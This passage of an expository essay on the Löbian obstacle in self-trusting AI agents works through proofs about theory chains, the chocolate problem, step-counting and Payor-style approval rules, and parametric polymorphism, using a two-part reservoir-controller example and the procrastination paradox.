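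Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, show how far a cleverer definition can go towards avoiding this. Their results concern two kinds of sentence beyond the Π1 sentences. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y that passes a mechanical test", such as "after every flood warning, the gate eventually opens". A Π3 sentence adds one more layer and has the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a mechanical test", such as "for every margin of error there is a date after which the water level always stays within it".

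| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an endless computable chain? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, and all its theories can be sound |
| It is right about every Π2 sentence | Yes, and its theories can all be right about Π2 sentences |
| It is right about every Π3 sentence | Not if the first theory is right about Π3 sentences |
| It is right about every sentence | Only if the theories are unsound |

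A drawback of the example that Pakhomov and Walsh construct for Π2 sentences is that each theory in it proves the false statement that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 sentence. This does not lead the theories to prove any false Π2 sentences.

Their proof for Π3 sentences works by removing the first theory. Let D be the statement that there is a chain of this kind whose first theory is right about Π3 sentences. Suppose D is true, and take such a chain.

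1. Without its first theory, the chain still descends. The statement that it does is a true Π2 sentence.
2. A theory that is right about Π3 sentences cannot refute a true Π2 sentence. So the first theory remains consistent when this sentence is added to it.
3. The first theory also proves that the second is right about Π3 sentences. Together with the added sentence, this implies D, with the second theory now in first place.

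A weak theory of arithmetic can carry out this argument. Adding D as an axiom would give a theory that proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem the weak theory must refute D. The argument fails for plain consistency at line 2, because a merely consistent theory may refute a true Π2 sentence.

Łełyk and Walsh found endless chains with these stronger certificates when the sequence need not be computable. Such chains are of little use to an agent that has to work out which theory its successor should use.

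The computable chains are also highly artificial. Pakhomov and Walsh observe that the theories mathematicians actually use seem to be linearly ordered by strength, with no infinite descent. A designer who picks familiar theories will therefore probably get a chain that ends at a weakest theory.

### The thesis advisor

A parable from an online discussion of the Löbian obstacle shows what could go wrong if reasoners simply trusted their equals. A mathematician tells a colleague about a surprising theorem. Asked for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and never states a theorem without checking it. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and the line of advisors goes back forever because history has no beginning in the story. Each mathematician has checked that their advisor reasons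 correctly and regards that as a proof, but nobody has ever proved the theorem itself.

Löb's theorem protects a consistent theory from this kind of empty support, because the mathematician cannot prove the step from "my advisor has a proof" to the theorem unless she can already prove the theorem. In the two-part agent, empty support does not require an infinite past, because A and B can cite each other.

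One proposed repair is to start the chain with a first advisor who states only what some fixed theory proves. Each later advisor then takes the previous one's reliability as an axiom. This works, and it amounts to using ranked theories, with the first advisor at level 0, the student at level 1, and so on. The objection is that an agent needs to trust its successors rather than its ancestors, and for an unlimited number of generations. A new controller at the reservoir can safely rely on the old one's records if its theory is one level higher. But the old controller had to approve the new one beforehand, and it could not do that from its lower level.

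Fallenstein's chain shows that a line of trust may not end even if each theory in it is weaker than the last. Some repairs to the Löbian obstacle guarantee that it ends by using a whole number that decreases at every step.

### A shared referee

Both halves could also certify a third theory, U, instead of each other. Each half can reason in its own theory but may move a gate only after finding a proof in U that the move is safe. For example, U could be PA while both halves reason in ZFC.

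A can now rely on B, because S certifies U and proves that B opens the gate only when it has a proof in U that opening it is safe. B can rely on A in the same way. This avoids the collapse, because neither S nor T has to prove that the other is right. The halves can even use the same theory.

Successors need more care because they may build successors of their own. If A′ can approve a new machine based on an S-proof, B has to certify S before approving A′, which brings back the problem of mutual certification. If A′ needs a U-proof instead, U has to prove that a machine acting on U-proofs is safe, so U would have to certify itself.

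The designer can get round this by replacing proof with inspection when a machine builds another. Every machine has a fixed outer program that checks a U-proof before each gate movement and allows the machine to build only machines with the same outer program. The hardware and the method of searching for proofs can still change freely. S can then prove, by induction on the generations, that every descendant moves a gate only on a U-proof. ZFC proves PA's soundness in a single statement that covers all dates: for every n, if PA proves P(n), then P(n). If S is ZFC and U is PA, S therefore proves that every gate movement by every descendant is safe.

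The drawback is that no descendant can ever act on anything U does not prove. Suppose a plan for the reservoir is safe only because the player always wins the hydra game. A and B can both prove in ZFC that the plan is safe, but if PA is the referee, neither they nor their descendants may carry it out. Before they retire, A and B could approve a stronger referee if ZFC certifies it, though never ZFC itself. After that, their descendants must keep the referee they inherited.

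A shared referee also removes the chance that one half will catch the other's mistakes, which is one of the attractions of having two. Since S and T both certify U, both must accept any false sentence that U proves. A single agent reasoning in ZFC could install the same outer program, so the second half is again unnecessary.

In *On the Löbian obstacle*, Bak similarly proposes that tiling agents should all trust one consistent system and therefore trust each other's proofs. Bak suggests looking for systems that can prove their own consistency among those in which every computation is guaranteed to finish, such as Gödel's system T and Girard's system F. But no consistent system that contains PA can prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, and Bak is unsure whether the trusted system needs to. A shared referee does not need to, because the halves prove U consistent from outside.

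## Conditional certificates and the counting of steps

Ranked theories, endless chains and shared referees all rely on outright certificates, in which one theory proves that another is right. A reasoner could instead ask only for a proof that its successor is safe if the reasoner itself is safe. Whoever built the first agent already had to assume it was safe, so a conditional certificate seems to add no new risk.

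### The chocolate problem

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a toy version of the tiling problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program X has to answer one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

Saying yes to chocolate stands for behaving safely. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it approves, every program those programs approve, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. Programs may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence, so the length of a proof search doesn't matter.

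The problem simplifies a game from Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). In each round, an opponent shows the player a program. The player can stop and keep the score so far, or double it by accepting the program, which then makes the player's next move. The opponent tries to get the player to accept a program that will eventually self-destruct and lose everything. A program is therefore safe to accept only if it never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe in the same way.

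Slepnev lists three simple winners for the chocolate problem. All of them say yes to chocolate, and they differ in what they approve:

- The refuser approves nothing.
- The copier approves Y if Y has exactly the same source code as the copier.
- The prover approves Y if PA proves that Y is a winner.

The refuser never has a successor, and the copier rejects a copy of itself if someone has corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, Yudkowsky raised the deeper objection that programs like the copier treat changing themselves as a special kind of action. If such an agent built a copy of itself out of transistors, its special rule would not apply, and it would have to judge the copy as it would any other machine.

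The prover is more flexible. If PA is sound, everything the prover approves is a winner, so the prover is a winner too, but it rejects itself. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate.

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that N is a winner, and the prover would approve N.
2. A winner never approves N.
3. So if the prover is a winner, PA is consistent.

PA can carry out this argument, so if PA proved that the prover is a winner, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

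### Assuming that the approver is a winner

Slepnev then tried a program X that says yes to chocolate and approves Y if PA proves this conditional:

If X is a winner, then Y is a winner.

X approves itself, because the conditional is then a logical truth. Unfortunately, it also approves every other program, whether or not the prover does. Let Y be any program, and let C be the conditional.

1. Suppose PA proves C. Then X approves Y, because that is how X works.
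2. If X is a winner, everything it approves is a winner, so Y is a winner. This is C.
3. PA can carry out lines 1 and 2, so PA proves □C → C.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

X therefore approves every program, including N, which makes X a loser. The statement PA proved, "If X is a winner, then N is a winner", is still true because X is not a winner, and an implication with a false premise is always true.

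A commenter on Fallenstein's post had suggested nearly the same rule in 2012, with a limit on proof length, but soon withdrew it because they couldn't show that the program was safe.

Neither Slepnev nor the other contributors discussed here considered pairs of programs, so the pair versions below are derived from their definitions. Let X and X′ both say yes to chocolate, and let each approve Y if PA proves "if X and X′ are both winners, then Y is a winner". If PA proves this conditional, X approves Y, so if X and X′ are both winners, Y must be a winner too. Löb's theorem again makes the conditional provable for every Y, so X and X′ both approve everything.

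The original idea behind the two-part agent was that neither half should vouch for itself. So suppose X relies only on X′, and X′ relies only on X. X approves Y if PA proves the statement C, "if X′ is a winner, then Y is a winner". X′ approves Y if PA proves the statement C′, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

1. If PA proves C, X approves Y, so if X is a winner, Y is too. PA therefore proves □C → C′.
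2. In the same way, PA proves □C′ → C.
3. So PA proves that if "C and C′" is provable, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves both C and C′.

Both halves again approve everything. Giving them different theories doesn't change this, because each theory can still derive which statements the other proves.

### Counting successions

The conditional rule fails because "X is a winner" covers the whole future at once. If X approves Y, the assumption that X is a winner immediately makes Y a winner. Slepnev's repair measures safety by the number of successions it covers:

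- A program is safe for one step if it says yes to chocolate.
- A program is safe for n + 1 steps if it says yes to chocolate and every program it approves is safe for n steps.

A winner is a program that is safe for every number of steps. Fallenstein had already used "safe for n steps" in 2012, in a method called parametric polymorphism that puts the counter into the theory.

The number of steps a program takes to lose does not depend on its running time. A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that a program could always take longer than X to lose by running X to completion and then saying no to chocolate. Slepnev replied that a program that says no to chocolate loses in one step, however long it takes to answer.

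A program Y is *at least as safe as* X if, for every n, Y is safe for n steps whenever X is. Slepnev's repaired program, the step-counter, says yes to chocolate, and it approves Y if PA proves that Y is at least as safe as the step-counter. It approves itself, any variant that PA proves behaves the same way, and every program that PA proves to be a winner.

To show that the step-counter is a winner, Slepnev uses induction on the number of steps:

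1. The step-counter is safe for one step, because it says yes to chocolate.
2. Suppose it is safe for n steps, and let Y be any program it approves. PA proves that Y is at least as safe as the step-counter.
3. PA is sound, so Y really is at least as safe, and is therefore safe for n steps.
4. This holds for every program the step-counter approves, so the step-counter is safe for n + 1 steps.

Line 3 assumes that PA is sound, an assumption PA cannot supply. PA cannot even prove that the step-counter is safe for two steps, because that includes rejecting N, and the step-counter would approve N if PA were inconsistent. A PA-proof of two-step safety would therefore yield a proof of Con(PA). The step-counter can still approve itself, because its test requires only a comparison.

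The argument that defeated the conditional rule no longer works, because if the step-counter approves Y and is safe for n steps, it follows only that Y is safe for n − 1 steps. For N, PA can refute the required statement, since the step-counter is safe for one step and N is not.

### Two step-counting halves

Suppose half A reasons in S and half B in T, and both say yes to chocolate. The obvious two-part version lets each half approve Y if its theory proves:

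For every n, if A and B are both safe for n steps, then Y is safe for n steps.

A approves B because the statement is a logical truth when Y is B, and B approves A for the same reason. If S and T are both sound, then both halves are winners by Slepnev's induction.

However, A would approve B whatever B's axioms were. Suppose T is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". B then approves a program that says yes to chocolate exactly if PA is inconsistent. This program says no, so B is a loser, and so is A for approving B. A's test cannot detect the problem because it assumes that B is safe.

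A better version removes the partner from the assumption. A approves Y if its theory proves that Y is at least as safe as A, and B approves Y if its theory proves that Y is at least as safe as B. Each half is then an ordinary step-counter with its own source code. Suppose first that both reason in PA, and let E be the statement that A and B are safe for the same numbers of steps.

1. Suppose PA proves E. Then whenever PA proves that a program is at least as safe as A, it also proves that the program is at least as safe as B, and vice versa. So A and B approve the same programs.
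2. Both also say yes to chocolate, so they are safe for the same numbers of steps. This is E.
3. PA can carry out lines 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves E.

Each half therefore approves the other, even if two programmers wrote them independently. This pair works because of Löb's theorem, which made the earlier pairs fail.

The halves can even have theories of different strength. Let A reason in PA and B in PA plus Con(PA). B approves A by an argument like the one just given, since every PA-proof is also a proof in B's theory. It is less obvious that A approves B, because B can prove more than A. For A to approve B, PA must prove that B is at least as safe as A.

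1. Suppose PA does prove this, and suppose A is safe for n steps. If n is 1, B is safe for one step too, because it says yes to chocolate. So let n be at least 2.
2. PA is consistent, since otherwise A would approve N and would not be safe for two steps.
3. Let Z be any program that B approves. PA proves "if PA is consistent, Z is at least as safe as B", and therefore, by line 1, "if PA is consistent, Z is at least as safe as A".
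4. Let Z* be a program that answers exactly as Z does if PA is consistent, and otherwise says yes to chocolate and approves nothing. PA proves that Z* is at least as safe as A, because either line 3 applies or Z* is a winner. So A approves Z*.
5. A is safe for n steps, so Z* is safe for n − 1. Since PA is consistent, Z gives the same answers as Z*, so Z is also safe for n − 1 steps.
6. This holds for every Z that B approves, so B is safe for n steps.

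PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves "if PA proves that B is at least as safe as A, then it is". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that B is at least as safe as A, and A approves B.

The argument works because the assumption that A is safe for two steps implies Con(PA), which is B's extra axiom. It does not lead A to approve every partner. If B's extra axiom were "PA is inconsistent", B would be safe for two steps only if PA were inconsistent. PA could then prove that B is at least as safe as A only if it also proved that A is unsafe, and a sound theory does not prove that.

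The same argument works with PA plus Con(PA) in place of PA. B therefore approves a partner that also assumes the consistency of B's own theory, and the theories can keep growing from one generation to the next. This does not break the Löbian obstacle, because A never proves B's theory sound. Someone outside must still assume that the theories are sound. The second half is again unnecessary, since a single step-counter could approve B as its successor.

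The result also depends on how strictly the chocolate problem defines safety. A counts as safe only if it would judge every possible program correctly, including ones like Z* that nobody would build. For a reservoir controller, "A is safe for two steps" might cover only the few successors that its operators would offer it, and might not imply Con(PA).

The toy problem also leaves out most of what an agent does. Slepnev made it harder in *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*. In each round, an agent must answer a difficult mathematical question about what a certain program will output, and also design the agent for the next round. The agent lacks the time to run the program, but it can find a proof of the answer in PA. It must use the same logic for both tasks, and its score is the number of correct answers across all rounds.

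Slepnev found a solution that also uses a conditional. The agent reasons in PA plus Con(PA) and at first ignores the question. It looks for helper programs for which it can prove "if every copy of me hands its question to this helper, the total score will be X", and picks the one with the highest score. The winning helper answers the question by searching for a proof in PA, and then names the original agent as the successor. In the next round the agent repeats the search and picks the same helper.

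This seems to meet every requirement, but Slepnev called it cheating because the agent has only found a roundabout way to copy itself. He could not say which principle would rule it out. He suggested that the next version of the problem require real self-improvement as well as reproduction, but did not know how to formalize that.

### Approving no more than the approver would

Wei Dai, another contributor to these discussions, emailed Slepnev an alternative rule that needs no counting. The program says yes to chocolate and approves Y if PA proves two things about Y:

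- Y says yes to chocolate.
- Every program that Y approves is one that Wei Dai's program approves too.

Wei Dai's program approves itself, since it approves only what it approves. If PA is sound, the program is also a winner. Suppose it approves Y, Y approves Z, and Z approves W. Then it approves Z because Y does, and W because Z does. It therefore approves every program in the chain, so they all say yes to chocolate.

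A pair version works the same way. Each half approves Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y approves only programs that at least one of the two halves approves. Each half meets this condition, so they approve each other.

Slepnev left the relationship between Wei Dai's program and the step-counter as an exercise, and reported only that he had found a program that the step-counter approves and Wei Dai's does not. He did not give the program away, but here is one that works. Let Z say yes to chocolate exactly if PA is consistent, and approve nothing. Let Y always say yes to chocolate, and approve Z exactly if PA is consistent. (Both can ask the oracle.)

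PA proves that Y is a winner, because Y approves Z only if Z's answer is yes. The step-counter therefore approves Y. To approve Y, Wei Dai's program needs a PA-proof that it would approve Z whenever Y does. But it approves Z only if PA proves that Z's answer is yes, that is, only if PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, that happens only if PA is inconsistent. So PA would have to prove "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". A sound theory does not prove this, so Wei Dai's program rejects Y.

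It also rejects the step-counter, which approves Y, but the step-counter approves Wei Dai's program. Let F be the statement that the step-counter approves everything that Wei Dai's program approves.

1. Suppose PA proves F, and Wei Dai's program approves some program V.
2. PA then proves that V says yes to chocolate and approves only programs that the step-counter approves.
3. Any such program is at least as safe as the step-counter. PA can prove this about V, so the step-counter approves V.
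4. So PA proves □F → F, and by Löb's theorem it proves F.

By F, Wei Dai's program is itself one that approves only what the step-counter approves, so the step-counter approves it.

Wei Dai's rule is therefore the stricter of the two. When he proposed an earlier version for Fallenstein's game in 2012, a commenter on Fallenstein's post pointed out a drawback of this strictness. An agent that wants a successor better than itself may not want to forbid the successor from doing anything the agent would not have done.

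### Proving that there will be a proof

James Payor came back to the chocolate problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Payor's idea is to change what a program has to prove about its successor. The prover looked for a proof that the successor and everyone after it would say yes to chocolate. Payor's bot looks for a proof that the successor is *good*, where:

good(X) means that X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X approves, □good(Y).

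A good program approves another program only if there is a proof that the other program is good. This definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma allows it because "good" appears on the right side of the definition only inside □, where it occurs as a code number. Payor's bot says yes to chocolate and approves Y if □good(Y).

The bot approves itself because PA proves that it is good. The bot is good if it says yes to chocolate and if □good(Y) holds for every Y that it approves. It approves Y exactly when □good(Y) holds, so the second condition is "if □good(Y), then □good(Y)". PA proves this immediately, so □good(bot) holds. Payor's website presents the result as an agent "that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions".

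Payor thinks the prover fails because it needs a single proof, of fixed length, that all later proofs of any length can be trusted. The new bot only has to prove that a proof will exist each time a successor appears.

However, being good is not the same as winning. A good program approves Y only when PA proves that Y is good. To conclude that Y really is good, and so says yes to chocolate, one must assume that PA is sound. Y's successor and every later one require the same assumption. Payor acknowledges this. As with the step-counter, the bot approves itself without proof that it is a winner.

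Löb's theorem shows that all solutions to the circular definition in Payor's post are equivalent. Suppose good₁ and good₂ both satisfy the definition. If PA proves that they apply to the same programs, then □good₁(Y) and □good₂(Y) hold for the same programs Y, so by the definition good₁ and good₂ do apply to the same programs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they do. Sawin's argument about the waterfall used Löb's theorem in much the same way. A commenter on Payor's post had worried that the definition might have infinitely many solutions. The bot would then approve copies that used its own version of "good" but reject variants that used another, and so be little better than the copier. The commenter later retracted the objection because the solutions are equivalent.

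The equivalence also implies that Payor's bot approves exactly the same programs as Wei Dai's. Wei Dai's program approves Y exactly when PA proves the statement g(Y), "Y says yes to chocolate and approves only programs that Wei Dai's program approves". So g(Y) means that Y says yes to chocolate and that □g(Z) holds for every Z that Y approves, which is Payor's definition of "good" with a different letter.

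Payor credited the idea to a commenter called Giles, who had suggested it 13 years earlier. Payor seems to be referring to Giles's suggestion, in the comments on Fallenstein's post, to call a program "quasi-safe" if it does not self-destruct at once, PA proves that it does not self-destruct after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it does not after two steps, and so on. In *How to cheat Löb's theorem my second try* (2012), Fallenstein suspected that Giles's idea and a version of Wei Dai's might be equivalent.

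Payor also claims that the new bot approves everything the prover approves. The proof sketch assumes that whenever a program approves Y, PA proves that the program approves Y. This is true of programs that approve Y when they find a proof, since PA can check the proof. It may be false of programs that approve Y because no proof of something exists. The program that approves Z if and only if PA is consistent is an example. Payor's bot rejects this program, although PA proves that it is a winner.

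### A reasonable bot that Payor's bot rejects

Payor gives another example of a program that the bot ought to approve but does not. This program, the double-checker, says yes to chocolate and approves Y if PA proves that PA proves that Y is good. If PA is sound, the double-checker approves the same programs as Payor's bot.

For Payor's bot to approve the double-checker, PA would have to prove □□good(Y) → □good(Y) for every Y. When Y is N, which PA proves is not good, the statement becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, its own inconsistency, so the bot rejects the double-checker. Payor calls the method brittle and concludes that it still does not let a program trust its own theory in general.

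Payor does not compare the bot with the step-counter on this example, but the step-counter approves the double-checker. Suppose the step-counter is safe for n steps, where n is at least 2, and the double-checker approves Y.

1. PA proves □good(Y). Consider a program that says yes to chocolate exactly if □good(Y) is true, and approves nothing. PA proves that it is a winner, so the step-counter approves it.
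2. The step-counter is safe for two steps, so this program does say yes. Therefore □good(Y) is true.
3. So Payor's bot approves Y. The step-counter approves everything that Payor's bot does, so it approves Y too, and Y is safe for n − 1 steps.
4. This holds for every Y that the double-checker approves, so the double-checker is safe for n steps.

The double-checker is also safe for one step, because it says yes to chocolate. PA can carry out the whole argument, so it proves that the double-checker is at least as safe as the step-counter.

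The step-counter can use the assumption that it is safe, which includes a limited amount of trust in PA. Payor's bot has no such assumption.

### Payor's rule with two theories

Suppose half A reasons in S and half B in T, each using Payor's rule for its own theory. B approves Y if T proves good_T(Y), where good_T(Y) means that Y says yes to chocolate and T proves good_T(Z) for every Z that Y approves. A does the same with S and good_S. If S and T are the same theory, good_S and good_T are equivalent, and the halves approve each other.

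Now suppose A is stronger, with S = T + Con(T). For B to approve A, T would have to prove:

For every Y, if S proves good_S(Y), then T proves good_T(Y).

Let Y say yes to chocolate exactly if T is consistent, and approve nothing. Then good_S(Y) and good_T(Y) both amount to Con(T). S proves Con(T) because Con(T) is one of its axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, T proves Con(T) only if T is inconsistent. So if T proved the statement above, it would prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory does not do. B therefore rejects A.

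A approves B, because S proves everything that T proves. So under Payor's rule, as under the Löbian obstacle, the stronger reasoner can approve the weaker one but not the other way round. But with step-counting, a reasoner using PA could approve a partner using PA plus Con(PA).

A designer could restore mutual approval by giving the halves a common definition of "good" that accepts a proof from either of them:

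good(X) means that X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X approves, S proves good(Y) or T proves good(Y).

A approves Y if S proves good(Y), and B approves Y if T proves good(Y). This makes both halves good by definition. PA can prove this, so S and T can too. The halves therefore approve each other whatever their theories are. If both theories are sound, both halves are winners.

But this has the same defect as the step-counting pair that assumed both halves were safe. Suppose S is inconsistent and T can prove it. T then proves that A approves N and is therefore a loser. B approves A anyway, because S also proves good(N), which is all the definition requires.

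## Trust with a falling parameter, and tasks handed over forever

A step-counter reasons in ordinary PA and counts steps only when it tests whether to approve a successor. Parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's method in the 2013 tiling paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, puts the count into the axioms instead. An agent can then rely on proofs in its own theory, as long as it takes each proof to support a slightly weaker claim than the one proved.

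### One theory with an unspecified number

Add to PA a new symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number. No axiom specifies which number it is. Call the enlarged theory K. For each formula φ, K has this axiom:

For all n, if κ > 0 and □_K φ(n), then φ(n)[κ\κ−1].

The notation [κ\κ−1] means that κ − 1 replaces κ throughout φ(n). So if K proves that the reservoir will be safe for κ days, an agent using K may conclude that it will be safe for κ − 1 days, unless κ is 0.

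Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved the theory sound by induction on the value of κ:

1. Let κ be 0. The new axioms make a claim only about κ > 0, so they are true, and so are all of K's theorems.
2. Suppose K's theorems are all true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. The new axioms now say that K's theorems are true when κ is n, which is the supposition. So K's theorems are also true when κ is n + 1.

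K's theorems are therefore true whichever number κ stands for, so K does not prove κ > 0, which is false when κ is 0.

### Where Löb's argument stops

If P does not mention κ, lowering κ leaves P unchanged, so K proves κ > 0 → (□P → P). This is very close to what Löb's theorem forbids. The first seven lines of Löb's proof go through as before, with L equivalent to □L → P, and give □L → □P. The rest changes:

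8. κ > 0 → (□P → P), by the new axiom.
9. κ > 0 → (□L → P), from lines 7 and 8.
10. κ > 0 → L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □(κ > 0 → L), from line 10 by D1.

The original proof had □L at line 11, so P followed. To get □L here, K would have to prove κ > 0.

One could try again with the sentence "if κ > 0, then P" in place of P. From a proof of this sentence, K can conclude only the version with κ replaced by κ − 1, which is "if κ − 1 > 0, then P". So K proves □(κ > 0 → P) → (κ > 1 → P). To apply Löb's theorem, the right-hand side would have to be κ > 0 → P, but K's result does not cover the case κ = 1. Starting from "if κ > 1, then P" instead leaves out κ = 2, and so on.

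### Approving a copy

Suppose an agent may take an action b if K proves Safe(b, κ), which means that b keeps the reservoir safe for the next κ days. If the agent finds no such proof, it closes the gates and shuts down for good, which is always harmless. A successor takes over the next day and follows the same rule, counting from its own first day. The agent can justify building an exact copy of itself:

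1. If κ is 0, there are no days to cover.
2. If κ > 0, the agent can check directly that building the copy does no damage today.
3. Tomorrow the copy either shuts down or takes an action b for which K proves Safe(b, κ).
4. By the new axiom, b is safe for κ − 1 days, counted from tomorrow.
5. Today and those κ − 1 days make κ days, so building the copy is safe for κ days.

The copy can use the same argument to build another copy. The agent loses a level when it relies on its successor's proof, but a day has also passed, so its successor can start again from κ. No generation needs a weaker theory than the one before.

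### Two halves that share κ

In the two-part agent, S and T both contain κ, and each half trusts the other one level down. S proves that if κ > 0 and □_T P(κ), then P(κ − 1), and T proves the same about S. If the other axioms of S and T are true, the induction that showed K is sound also shows that S and T are sound together.

The argument that made the naive pair collapse now runs as follows:

1. T proves κ > 0 → (□_S P(κ) → P(κ − 1)). This is B's certificate for A.
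2. S proves □_S P(κ) → □_T □_S P(κ), by Σ1-completeness.
3. S proves □_S P(κ) → □_T(κ > 0 → P(κ − 1)), from line 2 and a check of T's proof of line 1.
4. S proves κ > 1 → (□_S P(κ) → P(κ − 2)), from line 3 and A's certificate for B.

A's trust in B still leads back to trust in A, but two levels lower. If P does not mention κ, line 4 becomes κ > 1 → (□_S P → P), and Löb's argument fails because S cannot prove κ > 1.

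The pair can promise that the reservoir will be safe for κ days. When the halves take turns, each handover loses one level and takes one day, so the promise stays the same. If they consult each other on the same day, they do worse. When A knows only that B has proved a plan safe for κ days, A can conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1 days, and no day has passed to make up the difference. As before, A can avoid this loss if it can check B's finished proof and repeat it in S. A single agent using K can make the same promise and also loses only one level when it trusts itself, so the second half again adds nothing.

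### What κ stands for

Someone outside the agent who accepts that K is sound can conclude more than the agent can. If K proves that a plan is safe for κ days, the plan is safe for any number of days, because K's theorems hold for every value of κ. The agent cannot take this step, because K proves "if κ > 0, then K is consistent", and if the agent could replace κ with any number, K would prove its own consistency.

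So the agent approves successors without ruling out that κ is 0 and its theory is inconsistent. In comments on Squark's (2014) LessWrong post, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Soares explained that such agents cannot rule out becoming inconsistent after step κ, but this doesn't matter to their goals, which do not extend beyond that step. A designer therefore has to divide the goal into claims about individual time steps. Squark objected that this does not suit an agent that maximises expected utility, because if the utility depends only on the first κ steps and the agent knows nothing about κ, it cannot prove any useful bound on that utility.

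Squark had therefore separated κ from time in an earlier post. Squark's agents can ask a black box whether κ is greater than a given number, and the box always answers yes. They still believe that κ is finite, so they expect some later agent to get a different answer and the chain of successors to stop. Squark called this belief a delusion. The transfinite variant was meant to remove it by letting κ stand for an ordinal below some fixed limit, with this axiom for each formula φ:

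For all n and i, if □φ(n) and i is less than κ, then φ(n)[κ\i].

Here κ is a code for an ordinal, and "less than" compares the coded ordinals. An agent that had verified that κ is at least ω, the first ordinal after all the counting numbers, would know that the chain never ends. It would need to verify that κ is at least ω + 1 to know that its successor would know this too, and at least ω + ω to know that every later agent would.

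The proof has a gap because it has to pass from κ to κ − 1, and some ordinals, including ω, have no ordinal immediately below them. Squark added a note calling the formalism erroneous but left the post up for its discussion.

Soares doubted that ordinals would give an endless chain, since no sequence of ordinals can fall forever. Squark replied that the ordinals in this design do not fall, because the box adjusts its answers as the chain goes on. Soares also mentioned a different version by Fallenstein, which uses ordinals for goals such as "do this eventually, but you need not choose a deadline yet". An ordinal like ω suits such a goal because any step down from ω leads to a finite number, which can serve as the deadline.

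### The button nobody presses

Goals with no deadline cause trouble when agents trust their successors too freely. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the agent's theory certified itself, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove that its new default action is the worst one available.

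They also give an example that needs no formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that next time it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons this way at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

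The two-part agent can fall into the same trap without either half trusting itself. Suppose somebody has to press a button once to clear a blocked drain at the reservoir. A is on duty on odd days and B on even days. Whoever is on duty presses the button unless its theory proves that somebody will press it on a later day. (Each half can ask an oracle what its theory proves.) Let P₂ be the statement that somebody presses the button on day 2 or later, P₃ the same for day 3, and so on. On day 1, A can reason as follows:

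1. On day 2, B will either press the button or have a T-proof of P₃.
2. If T proves P₃, then P₃ is true. This is A's certificate for B.
3. Either way, somebody presses the button on day 2 or later, so P₂ is true.

S therefore proves P₂, and A waits. On day 2, B reasons the same way about A, so T proves P₃ and B waits too. Nobody ever presses the button, although both theories prove that somebody will.

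Line 1 only describes B's program, so the false conclusion depends on the certificate at line 2. T's proof of P₃ depends on B's certificate for A about P₄, which depends on A's certificate for B about P₅, and so on without end. None of these proofs depends on anyone pressing the button. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the flaw as an induction with no base case.

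Two fixed theories that certify each other on every sentence are inconsistent anyway. But the paradox also affects endless chains of agents, where a new agent with its own theory takes over each day and each theory certifies only the next one. These theories can be consistent, but each proves the false statement that somebody will press the button.

The example also gives a short proof of the earlier limit on chains for Π3 sentences, which Łełyk and Walsh state in terms of a property called 2-consistency. The statement about the button is a Π3 sentence, because it says that on some day no number codes a proof that would let the agent on duty wait. If each theory in a computable chain proved that the next one is right about Π3 sentences, each would prove this statement, every agent would wait, and the statement would be false.

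### What each handover has to cost

Parametric polymorphism blocks the argument at line 2. If S trusts T only one level down, S proves "if κ > 0 and T proves P₃, then P₃". A can then derive only "if κ > 0, then P₂", which does not allow it to wait. Unless S has some other proof of P₂, A presses the button.

The same method lets an agent approve a safe copy of itself because a claim that no harm will occur is automatically true when κ is 0. For example, "the reservoir is safe for the next 0 days" is true whatever happens. But "somebody presses the button within the next 0 days" is false, so a promise to press the button is broken if nobody has pressed it by the time κ reaches 0.

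An agent that refuses all such trust also avoids procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle stops an agent that reasons in ZFC from justifying the wait, so it presses the button at once. They warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

A and B therefore need a rule that tracks and limits how many times they rely on each other's unseen proofs. They have to turn down safe successors if the rule allows no such reliance, but without a limit they can hand the same task back and forth forever. For a task, the rule also has to ensure that one of them acts before they reach the limit. For example, if B's program makes it press the button on day 10 whatever it has proved, A can prove on day 9 that B will press it, and can safely wait.

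### Partial solutions and their limits

Fallenstein and Soares first consider the ranked descent, which allows an agent starting at level 7 only seven rewrites. They find Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories more promising, although its certificates cover only claims that some search never halts. "This plan earns at least as much reward as the default" does not look like such a claim, since it compares two infinite sums. They make it into one by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite. If each step's reward is at most 1 before discounting, the comparison is equivalent to this:

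For all M and N, the plan's reward up to step M, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least the default's reward up to step N.

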